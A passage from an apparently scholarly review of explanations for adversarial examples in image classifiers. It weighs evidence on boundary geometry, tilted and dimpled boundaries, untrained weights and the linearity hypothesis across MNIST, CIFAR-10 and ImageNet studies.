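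They did this for two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, that a change of a given ℓ2 length was enough to push across a boundary along the first and the tenth direction. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues published, divided by each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

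| Length of the change | Standard training, direction 1 | Standard training, direction 10 | Adversarial training, direction 1 | Adversarial training, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by just over one step out of 255. In the network with standard training, a change of this length was enough to reach a boundary for 98 of the 100 images along the best direction and for 89 along the tenth best. The distance to the boundary kept growing slowly along later directions, and the changes needed to reach it were still hard to see at the fiftieth. In the adversarially trained network, they became noticeable at about the twentieth.

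As Paiton and colleagues added dimensions, the average distance to the boundary along random directions between the perpendicular ones rose smoothly, but less than in proportion to the number of dimensions. In a minority of cross-sections, the boundary was much further away between two of the perpendicular directions than along them.

These results count against the idea that adversarial images lie in small, isolated pockets. If they did, an attack might find a pocket in one direction, but we would have no reason to expect others almost as close in dozens of perpendicular directions, or to expect the boundary to stay close in the directions between them. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the measurements also contradict a proposal that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial images.

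The slow growth of the average distance is weaker evidence than it looks. In a subspace of m dimensions that includes the shortest path to a flat boundary, the typical distance along a random direction also grows smoothly and less than proportionally, roughly as √m. The perpendicular directions are more informative. If a boundary is flat and the first direction is the shortest path to it, a direction at right angles runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. The other nine classes could supply at most nine flat boundaries, and therefore at most nine directions that reach one. Finding 50 suggests that the boundary bends or folds around the image in at least some directions. It isn't proof, because if the search missed the exact shortest path, later directions could still move partly towards the same flat boundary.

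This is consistent with the finding that the boundary is flat in most directions. Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary can bend in all fifty and still look flat in a random cross-section.

### Curvature and training method

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at points near 50 of the images, along ten directions for each. This required networks with smooth internal functions, because the usual ones have kinks where curvature is undefined. At every point, the boundary had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. It bent more in the directions the attack found than in random ones. It was also more curved between an image and its adversarial copy than between two ordinary test images.

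The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary in both places. The flattening was greatest in the directions the attack had found and smaller in random directions. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, training methods that directly penalise curvature also make networks more robust, which suggests that the flattening itself contributes to robustness.

Paiton and colleagues compared the effect of training with that of network design by repeating the measurements on WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network. With standard training, the boundaries of the two designs were nearly the same distance away. With adversarial training, the larger network's boundaries were further away. Both differences were much smaller than the gap between standard and adversarial training. The curvature profiles also looked alike, although the researchers were able to test only ten images on the larger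 network. Both designs belong to the same family, so we can learn little from the comparison about networks built on other principles.

Adversarial training also affected which classes lay near an image. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the wrong labels around an image were more varied for eight of the ten classes, all except "bird" and "ship". In the larger network, this held for only six classes. Paiton and colleagues interpret the greater variety as a sign that closeness is less related to meaning, since the classes near a cat image, for instance, are less likely to be mainly other animals. This interpretation is tentative because the results in the larger network were mixed.

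### How far to trust the measurements

All of these distances are upper bounds, because a better search could find shorter changes. Shorter changes would strengthen the claim that the boundary is close but might alter the conclusions about how it bends. The search stopped at 50 directions for every image, so 50 is not a natural limit.

Another limitation probably makes the boundary look closer than it is. Paiton and colleagues left out random directions in which pixel values would have to fall below 0 or rise above 1 before the label changed. They kept at least 40% of the directions for the network with standard training and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. Larger changes are more likely to push pixels outside the permitted range, so the distances to the boundary in the omitted directions are probably longer than average.

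This choice avoids a problem in some earlier studies, which cut off out-of-range pixel values and so changed the angles between directions. When Paiton and colleagues checked one such method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of supposedly perpendicular directions was still perpendicular.

The boundary seems to be close in far fewer directions for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, although Paiton and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent. In the MNIST network with standard training, a change of length 2 reached a boundary for about 98% of images along the first direction, about half along the third and about 5% along the tenth. Many MNIST pixels are already at their minimum or maximum value, which makes the search harder, so the true distances may be shorter. As they stand, these figures don't support the idea that every image classifier has a boundary close to its images in dozens of directions.

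The paper's abstract also gets one result wrong. It refers to how much both distances and curvatures "reduce" after adversarial training. Curvature falls, but the distances grow, as the body of the paper and the table above show.

In both the new measurements and the 2017 study, the boundary near ordinary images tends to curve away from those images in networks with standard training. One table in the 2017 paper gives the opposite signs for the curvature, but in the paper's text and detection rule, negative values correspond to ordinary images, so the table's labels are probably swapped.

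The agreement is reassuring because Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested two of these formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known exactly, and both gave errors. One formula's errors are exactly what a single extra curvature of zero would produce, and one extra value hardly matters among 3,071. The other formula, which also appears in the 2017 paper, gave errors that were sometimes enormous. It omits a step that scales the slope to unit length, so the operation the paper calls a projection isn't one. If the step was missing only from the written formula and not from the researchers' code, the 2017 values would be sound. Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier calculations may have been correct for the cases they covered.

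Even within the space spanned by the 50 directions, the boundary of the network with standard training curved away from the image on average. That should make the boundary harder to reach from the side, yet the search kept finding a nearby boundary in directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The later directions may reach the boundary where it curves towards the image, since every point had some directions of this kind. Or they may reach other parts of the boundary, some with different classes on the far side. Curvature at a single point can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither explains why training leaves the boundary so close to the data. Accounts of tilted or dimpled boundaries try to answer that question.

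## Tilted and dimpled boundaries as the cause

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs take up very little of pixel space. Researchers assume that photographs lie on or near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 pictures of a single class vary in only about 20 dimensions, in a pixel space of 3,072.

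A network's training and test images all come from near this manifold. They show how well the boundary separates the classes there, but leave its position in the rest of pixel space largely undetermined. Two proposals use this freedom to explain why the boundary ends up so close to the data. Tanay and Griffin (2016) suggested that it tilts until it lies almost alongside the data. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, suggested that it settles along the whole manifold and then bends slightly around the training images.

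### A tilt that costs almost no accuracy

Suppose each picture consists of two numbers. The first is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The second is noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes, so it doesn't help predict the label. A classifier with weights (1, 0) doesn't use the noise. Its boundary is the line on which the first number is zero, and the average picture of each class is at a distance of 1 from that line.

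If the weights are instead (1, 20), the score becomes the first number plus 20 times the second, so the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. A picture gets the wrong label only if this amount outweighs the first number. That requires noise five standard deviations from its average, which happens to about one picture in 3.5 million. But the weights have a length of √401, or about 20, so the boundary is only about 0.05 from the average picture of each class.

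The shortest path to the boundary has also changed direction. From (1, 0) it leads to about (0.9975, −0.05), so almost all of the change is in the noisy number. The end point has more extreme noise than practically any real picture, so a test set wouldn't reveal the problem. The tilt causes more errors if the first number also varies within each class. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the tilt would raise the error rate from 0.04% to 0.28%.

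Tanay and Griffin measure tilt by comparing a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives a picture the label of the class whose average picture is closer. The weights of the nearest-centroid classifier point from one class average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between these weights and those of the classifier being measured. In the example, the deviation angle is zero for the weights (1, 0) and 87.1° for the weights (1, 20).

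Their measure of adversarial strength starts from a mirror image, the picture we get by reflecting another picture through the boundary. If i and j are the average pictures of the two classes and m(i) is the mirror image of i, the strength is

s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

The strength s is zero if reflecting one average picture produces the other, because the classifier then changes its answer only when the picture has fully changed class. The strength approaches 90° as the mirror image gets closer to the original. With the weights (1, 20), the mirror image of (1, 0) is about 0.1 from the original and 2 from the other class average. The ratio of the second distance to the first is 20, so s is 87.1°, the same as the deviation angle. Tanay and Griffin show that the strength equals the deviation angle whenever the boundary passes midway between the class averages. In that case, the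 distance from each average to the boundary is half the distance between the averages, multiplied by the cosine of the deviation angle.

They also worked out how many labels a tilt changes. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)]

Here r is the standard deviation of the data along the direction of the tilt, divided by the standard deviation along the untilted weights. If r is 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the data do not vary at all in the direction of the tilt, r is zero and no label changes. So a linear classifier can have a boundary extremely close to the data and still be accurate, provided that the data hardly vary in some directions.

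Photographs vary little along many directions in pixel space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance among CIFAR-10 images. The other 2,856 directions account for the remaining 5%.

### Overfitting as the reason for the tilt

Tilting a boundary may barely reduce accuracy, but that doesn't explain why training would produce a tilt. Tanay and Griffin attribute it to overfitting, in which a classifier adapts to accidental details of its training images. They tested this explanation with linear support vector machines, which look for the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. A setting called regularisation controls how far the machine can ignore awkward training images to keep the gap wide. When regularisation is weak, the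 machine has to fit nearly all of them.

Tanay and Griffin first tested a linear classifier on artificial pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was always random static, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, and its deviation angle was zero. Changing a picture's label meant turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which anyone would notice. Tanay and Griffin use this result against the linear explanation, because the classifier was linear but had no adversarial images.

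They then replaced 5% of the pictures in each class with pure static. No classifier can label static correctly more than half the time, so the lowest achievable error rate was 2.5%. With suitable regularisation, the machine's deviation angle was still only 3°. Without it, the machine fitted every piece of static in the training set, and the angle rose to 87°. By the cosine rule, the distance from a class average to the boundary fell from about 34 to about 1.6. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, a change of length 1.6 moves each value by about four steps out of 255. The perturbations were barely visible and looked like fine static, much like the pattern added to the panda, even though the classifier was linear.

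Tanay and Griffin found the same trend in real images when they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. As they weakened the regularisation in seven stages, the deviation angle grew from about 4° to 83°, which left the boundary about an eighth as far from the class averages. The test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. Weakening the regularisation further brought the training error towards zero but raised the test error, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits varied little.

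They separated the tilt that makes a classifier more accurate from any further tilt, a form of overfitting that only makes its boundary easier to reach. They hypothesized that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of this overfitting, since adversarial images for deep networks resemble those produced by the further tilt. Their experiments did not include deep networks.

The hypothesis does not easily explain why deep networks that classify unaltered test images very well are still easy to attack, because the largest tilts in the digit experiment came with worse test results. Another of Tanay and Griffin's experiments comes closer to this combination of accuracy and vulnerability. They rescaled the digit images so that every direction had the same variance, trained a machine with the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, and converted its weights back to pixel values. Its test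 error was only 1.5%, but its deviation angle was practically 90°. The rescaling had magnified directions with almost no variance, including some in which the only variance came from rounding errors.

In that machine, regularisation kept the weights small for the rescaled numbers, but the equivalent weights for pixels could still be large. The same may be true of a deep network, because the usual penalties apply to each layer's weights and don't directly limit how steeply the output changes with the pixels. A large tilt is therefore compatible with good accuracy, but this also weakens the claim that overfitting is the cause.

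### From a tilted line to a dimpled sheet

In the two-number example, the tilted boundary passes 0.05 below the average picture of one class and 0.05 above the average picture of the other. A straight line can do this because there are only two groups of pictures. If groups from the two classes alternated along the first axis, the boundary would have to weave below one group and above the next. Shamir and colleagues propose this shape for real networks. They note that their boundaries look like Tanay and Griffin's tilted ones when we zoom in on the space between two training points.

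In the dimpled manifold model of Shamir and colleagues, training has two phases. They expect the first, the clinging phase, to be fast. An untrained network's boundary has a random position, so it may pass well above some part of the manifold. Images of one class are then on the wrong side of it, and images of the other class are on the right side. Training pushes the boundary down towards the misclassified images, and nothing pushes it away from the others. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the same process pushes it up. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side.

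Shallow bulges are enough if the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. With a slope of 20 in that direction, a bulge 0.05 deep changes the score by 1. A gentler slope would require deeper bulges and sharper bends between neighbouring images of different classes, which Shamir and colleagues expect to be harder to learn. The steep slope also lets an attacker change an image's classification by moving it only a tiny distance.

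Shamir and colleagues derive several predictions from this picture. Adversarial perturbations should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and therefore look like noise rather than the target class. Making a network robust should reduce its accuracy somewhat, because limiting the slope forces the boundary to bend more sharply. Adversarial training should deepen the bulges, lengthening the route off the manifold. The best attack should then run partly along the manifold, so that the perturbations start to resemble the target class.

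They observed the two phases directly in small artificial problems. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training set), then developed gentle bulges around the two classes.

Nobody can draw the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network, so Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the boundary while training a ResNet-50. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This agrees with the dimpled manifold model, but it doesn't show that the boundary follows the manifold. A boundary that came close to each image in an unrelated direction could produce the same curve. They also note that the distance was already small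 before training began, so the boundary's movement toward the manifold during training can account for only part of the closeness.

Two of the measurements in the previous section are hard to reconcile with the model. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, whereas deeper bulges should bend it more. They measured curvature only at certain points, though, so the boundary could bend sharply elsewhere. They also found nearby boundaries in more perpendicular directions than one flat sheet per wrong class could produce, so the model would have to include additional bending to account for the rest.

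### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

To test whether attacks on real networks leave the manifold, Shamir and colleagues had to estimate where the manifold is. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Slightly changing each number in the list changes the reconstruction, and those changes give a set of directions along the manifold. Any direction at right angles to all of these counts as off-manifold.

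They ran a multi-step attack on each image three times: without restrictions, only along the estimated manifold, and only off it. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the changes needed, as a multiple of the length for the unrestricted attack. The last column, a comparison they did not make in this form, uses the √(d/m) rule from the previous section to predict the result for a random subspace with as many dimensions as the estimated manifold.

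| Images | Pixel values | Dimensions of the estimated manifold | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along a random subspace (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Restricting the attack to off-manifold directions made almost no difference, while restricting it to the manifold made the necessary changes about four to six times as long. Shamir and colleagues present this as support for their model, but any attack confined to a small share of the dimensions needs longer changes, even if those dimensions have no special role. The boundary was closer along the estimated manifold than expected for a random subspace of the same size on MNIST and ImageNet, and further away only on CIFAR-10.

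The angles of the unrestricted perturbations support the same conclusion. The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, as is almost any vector in a space with so many dimensions. On MNIST, the part along the manifold averaged 27% of the perturbation's length, compared with 14% expected for random noise. The figures were 18% and 15% on ImageNet, and 18% and 20% on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues discuss this baseline and suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier does well on it. That doesn't explain why ImageNet is also above the baseline.

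These results still rule out the more reassuring possibility that networks respond only to the ways in which photographs actually differ. The networks are about as sensitive to an average direction off the manifold as to an average direction along it, and far more directions lie off it. If they did respond only to those differences, their slopes would lie within the manifold, and attacks confined to it would need no larger changes than unrestricted ones.

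The estimate of the manifold is also rough. The autoencoders' reconstructions differed from the original images by average distances of 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks needed changes of only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. The manifold directions were therefore calculated at a point much further from the image than the adversarial copy was. The squared errors published for the same autoencoders imply smaller distances, at most 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on ImageNet, but even these exceed the attacks' changes. The manifold may also have far fewer dimensions than the attack assumed. Shamir and colleagues used 3,584 for ImageNet and acknowledge that this may be too high, while Salvatore and colleagues estimate roughly 20 for a class of ImageNet photographs. If the lower figure is right, most of the directions in the "on-manifold" attack led off the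 manifold.

The pictures from these experiments support the model better than the distances do. The on-manifold part of one MNIST perturbation began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2. On CIFAR-10, another tinted the grass around a plane blue, like the sea around a ship. The off-manifold parts had no such meaning. This suggests that the autoencoders found directions that matter to people, though imprecisely.

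The noisy look of most published perturbations is weaker evidence, because much of the noise comes from the choice of norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, as in the panda attack, background pixels with tiny slopes change as much as any others. Shamir and colleagues themselves found that ℓ2 perturbations look much less random and tend to follow the outline of the object.

Adversarial images can also lie on the manifold. According to Shamir and colleagues, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) showed that ordinary adversarial images leave the manifold, and argued that those on it are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on pictures that could have appeared in a test set. Explaining such mistakes doesn't require a tilt or a dimple, because if a network places the boundary between two classes slightly wrongly within the manifold, some plausible pictures will be on the wrong side. Stutz and colleagues also argued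 that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict, whereas the dimpled model predicts a trade-off between them.

On-manifold changes can also be too small for people to see. The average on-manifold change in the ImageNet experiment had a length of 0.85, which is about half a step out of 255 per value when spread over 150,528 values. If the estimated directions are roughly right, an ImageNet network would still be vulnerable to invisible changes if its off-manifold weaknesses disappeared. The two proposals can therefore explain at most why off-manifold attacks are easier.

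### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues proved that training leaves a simple kind of network sensitive to changes that lead away from the data. The reason is easiest to see in MNIST, where some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in nearly every picture. The network multiplies each pixel value by a weight. A weight that always multiplies zero has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it at its random starting value. An attacker who brightens that pixel makes the random weight affect the network's output.

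Their theorem generalises this to data in a linear subspace of pixel space. The network has two layers and computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

where the sum runs over m hidden units, and the sign of N(x) determines the label. Each training step changes the weights wᵢ by adding multiples of training images. If all these images lie in the subspace, so do the changes, and the part of each wᵢ at right angles to the subspace stays exactly as it was. (In the theorem, training adjusts only the wᵢ and leaves the uᵢ fixed at ±1/√m.)

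With standard random starting weights, these leftover parts are large enough to matter. If the pixel space has d dimensions, of which ℓ are at right angles to the data, and k of the m hidden units are active for a picture, then the slope of the output in the unused directions is almost certainly at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

For MNIST pictures reduced to 32 dimensions, d is 784 and ℓ is 752. If half of the units are active, the slope is at least 0.49. It would be zero in a classifier that ignored the unused directions.

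A steep slope doesn't prove that a label will change, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a perturbation at right angles to the data can change the label. Its direction is the same for every picture in a class and reversed for the other class, so it resembles the universal perturbations found in real networks. When the data leave a fixed share of the dimensions unused and enough units are active, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times the network's output. For the pictures nearest the boundary, that output grows very slowly with d, while the length of a typical picture grows as √d, so the perturbation becomes small relative to the picture in high dimensions.

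The second theorem applies only to very small networks, because it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). With natural logarithms, this permits no more than three hidden units for MNIST pictures and about 200 for ImageNet pictures. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof, and the theorem on slopes doesn't require it.

This mechanism differs from Tanay and Griffin's. Their support vector machines never tilted in directions in which the digits had no variance, because a tilt there can't help fit the training images. A neural network can start with a tilt in such directions and keep it through training. This mechanism therefore doesn't require overfitting, so it is consistent with vulnerable networks doing well on test images.

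If the leftover weights cause the problem, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST pictures reduced to 32 dimensions and on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, then attacked 200 points in each case. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger factors moved the boundary further away for attacks in the unused directions and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data's own subspace. This is better evidence of a cause than the measurements on ready-trained networks, because the researchers changed one thing and saw the predicted result. However, they had already removed all variation outside the subspace from the data.

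A penalty on large weights should also help, because it shrinks the leftover parts of the weights at every step. After T steps they are (1 − ηλ)^T times their original size, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The MNIST network that Shamir and colleagues attacked used such a penalty, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001. Assuming the usual 60,000 training images, their settings amount to 12,000 steps, which would shrink the leftover parts by only 1.2%. Training would have to last about 3.7 million steps to reach the level at which Melamed and colleagues guarantee a gentle slope. Melamed and colleagues derived their formula for a simpler network, but it shows why an ordinary penalty might do little against this weakness, even though Tanay and Griffin were right that a strong enough one can help.

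Real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, and their manifold is probably curved. Training therefore adjusts many of the weights that stay fixed in the theorem. Melamed and colleagues list the extension to curved manifolds as an open problem. So far, the theorem proves that weights left unchanged by training can cause adversarial images, but not that they cause most of those found in deep networks.

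Adversarial changes can transfer between networks, which is a reason to doubt that leftover weights explain them. Two networks with independent random starting weights have independent leftover weights, so a perturbation built from one network's leftover weights should affect the other about as much as random noise does. But the adversarial changes of Szegedy and colleagues caused far more errors in a second MNIST network than noise did. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, notes that a second model may even give the image the same wrong label as the first.

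Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model, and hope that the shape of the manifold, which all the networks share, will help to explain it. A shared manifold could explain why every network has a boundary nearby, but not why a step off the manifold in one particular direction, out of thousands, leads to the same wrong class in different networks. The networks would have to learn similar slopes in the directions off the manifold, and they could learn them only from variation present in the training images. Tanay and Griffin's low-variance directions are therefore better candidates for explaining transfer than directions with no variance, provided that the slight variation in them is consistently related to the labels.

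## Linearity as the cause

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial images arise because deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers. If a linear classifier has enough inputs, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in its score. On this account, adversarial images don't require a tilted, dimpled or jagged boundary.

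### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts from the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit file can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should give two pictures the same label if no pixel value differs by more than that. For a linear classifier with weights w, the score of an altered picture x + η contains

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

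If no value may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is η = ε·sign(w), which moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

ε · m · n

Reversing the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

ε has to be small enough that people can't see the change, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels. If m also stays the same, the effect of an invisible change grows in proportion to n. Suppose m is 0.01 and every input value changes by 1/255. The score then changes by 0.03 for an MNIST picture, which has 784 inputs, and by 5.9 for an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528. If the score is the log-odds of the correct label, a drop of 5.9 turns 90% confidence in the right label into almost 98% confidence in the wrong one.

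The linearity explanation is a claim about geometry, although "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents it as an alternative to earlier geometric ideas. For a linear classifier with n inputs and mean absolute weight m, the ℓ∞ distance from a picture to the boundary is |w·x + b| / (m·n). The paper argues that this distance will be small if n is large, which offers a reason why the boundary is close.

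Linearity also explains how the classifier behaves past the boundary, which the boundary's position alone doesn't determine. A linear score changes at a constant rate, so it keeps changing after it crosses zero. A step twice as long as the distance to the boundary makes the classifier as confident in the wrong label as it originally was in the right one, and a longer step makes it more confident.

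Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that their designers keep them nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. The common ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even units with an S-shaped response usually operate in the nearly straight middle part of the curve. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network could in principle learn to keep its output constant around each training image while still telling the images apart, but ordinary training doesn't require it.

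### Evidence from one-step attacks

The simplest test used logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. The classifier was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and had an error rate of 1.6%, which the fast gradient sign method raised to 99% with an ε of 0.25. For a linear classifier, this method finds the most damaging perturbation of a given ℓ∞ size, so the result also shows how close the digits were to the boundary. In the ℓ∞ norm, 99% of them were either within 0.25 of it or already on the wrong side.

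The researchers then attacked classifiers of all ten digits with the same ε. The table gives the error rates under attack and, where they published it, the average confidence in the wrong labels.

| Classifier of MNIST digits | Error under attack | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 91.1% | not given |
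| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

At an ε of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. The images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after rescaling, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Goodfellow and colleagues take the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for linearity. The method measures the slopes once, at the original image, and then takes a long step. If the slopes changed completely along the way, the step would be little better than random noise, so its success is reasonable evidence that the slopes remain useful over some distance. On MNIST, however, the step changes the image visibly. They defend its size on the grounds that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink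 or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate such changes, as people do. Even so, the MNIST results provide little evidence about the invisible changes that fool ImageNet networks.

They also traced the ten logits of a maxout network as they moved a handwritten "4" forwards and backwards along the attack direction. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network labelled the digit correctly only in a narrow range around the original, and the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, at least for that digit and direction. The straight pieces alone prove little, because a maxout network's logits are always made of straight pieces. Their length, which was visible in a plot, and the logits' continued growth along them are more informative.

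Radial basis function (RBF) networks provided a contrast. A unit in such a network responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, and its response fades in every direction away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues call these networks naturally immune because they have low confidence when they are fooled. The average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits but only 1.2% on mistakes under attack. (It can be below 10% with ten classes because these outputs don't have to add up to one.)

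The RBF network still mislabeled more than half of the attacked digits. A stronger attack might have fooled it more often, since a single step along the initial slopes suits a linear classifier much better. The experiment therefore supports linearity as an explanation for high confidence much more than as an explanation for the wrong label. The researchers also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its own training images.

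### Rival hypotheses and the same wrong label

Goodfellow and colleagues tested two other explanations. One is that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to separate classes. If so, a model that also learns what digits look like might resist the attack. The MP-DBM, a model of this kind, misclassified 0.88% of unaltered digits and 97.5% of attacked ones. The researchers acknowledge that another kind of generative training might still help.

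If adversarial images instead exploited accidental quirks of individual networks, averaging many networks should make the images ineffective. The researchers averaged twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. An attack on the whole group made it misclassify 91.1% of the digits, about the same error rate as an attack on a single network produced. An attack computed for one of the twelve still made the group misclassify 87.9%, so the networks evidently shared most of the weakness.

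On the linear account, a perturbation needs only to point roughly in the direction of the slopes and be large enough. Adversarial images should therefore fill broad regions, and a perturbation that fools one network should often fool another with similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the slopes are similar because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Paiton and colleagues measured nearby boundaries in many directions and present the results as support for the claim about broad regions.

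To test the suggestion about similar slopes, the 2014 study took digits that fooled a deep maxout network and ran them through a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label to 54.6% of them, and the RBF network to 16.0%. Among the digits each classifier got wrong, the softmax classifier's label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network's matched it 54.3% of the time. These figures imply that the digits fooled the softmax classifier about 65% of the time and the RBF network about 29% of the time.

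The agreement is far above the 11% expected if the second classifier picked one of the nine wrong labels at random, but that is a weak baseline. A distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so two classifiers could agree on "9" even if their slopes differ. The greater agreement with the linear classifier is better evidence for linearity. The researchers claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of these shared mistakes.

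### Larger images and harmless linear classifiers

Tanay and Griffin object that the ε·m·n formula leaves out the size of the original score. If we add more pixels of the same kind, w·η grows, but so does w·x, and the ratio between them stays the same.

They tested this by enlarging the handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which raised n from 784 to 40,000. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added slight noise. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, either perturbation changes each pixel by about 0.16, so the larger images were not noticeably easier to attack.

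Enlarging a picture by interpolation adds pixels but almost no information, so the experiment may not represent images that are more complex as well as larger. The result still contradicts the formula, which depends on the number of inputs, not on the information they contain.

The number of inputs can still matter if the weights match the images poorly. Suppose an image has n pixel values of size v, and every weight has size m. An attack that changes each pixel value by ε can then change the score, w·x, by ε·m·n. If the weights have the same pattern of signs as the image, the products in w·x add up to m·v·n, and the attack needs an ε of v to bring the score to zero, however large n is. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most of the products cancel and the score is typically only about m·v·√n. The attack then needs an ε of only about v/√n, which is v/388 for an ImageNet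 image.

The enlarged digits resemble the first case because, as Tanay and Griffin show, the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the visible difference between the classes. Randomly initialised networks resemble the second case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the original argument for these networks. The usual starting weights have a variance of 1/n, so their average size shrinks as 1/√n, and an attack changes the output in proportion to √n instead of n. The effect of the same ε therefore grows about 14-fold from MNIST to ImageNet, compared with 192-fold under the original argument.

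Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n rule for many common network designs at the start of training. In their experiments, vulnerability still depended on input size after training, with or without adversarial images. This dependence weakened as they penalised steep slopes more heavily, and eventually disappeared. So a larger input doesn't necessarily make a trained classifier more vulnerable, even if it did at the start of training.

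The second objection is that some linear classifiers are barely vulnerable. The 2014 paper states that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial images. Tanay and Griffin's classifier of black and white half-images is a counterexample because it had no adversarial images. About 5,000 of its pixels had substantial weights of the same sign, so a small ε did change the score by ε·m·5,000. But the scores of the two classes were m·5,000 apart, so reaching the boundary took an ε of 0.5.

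Tanay and Griffin's third objection is that the attacks on linear digit classifiers and on GoogLeNet don't look like the same phenomenon. The changes to the digits are large and smooth, while the perturbation of GoogLeNet's panda image is faint and looks like static. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a person wouldn't readily connect the digit pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7, but Tanay and Griffin see the difference between the average digits in it. This disagreement is partly about how to display the weights, because the two groups used different norms, and taking only the signs of the weights makes a pattern harder to recognise.

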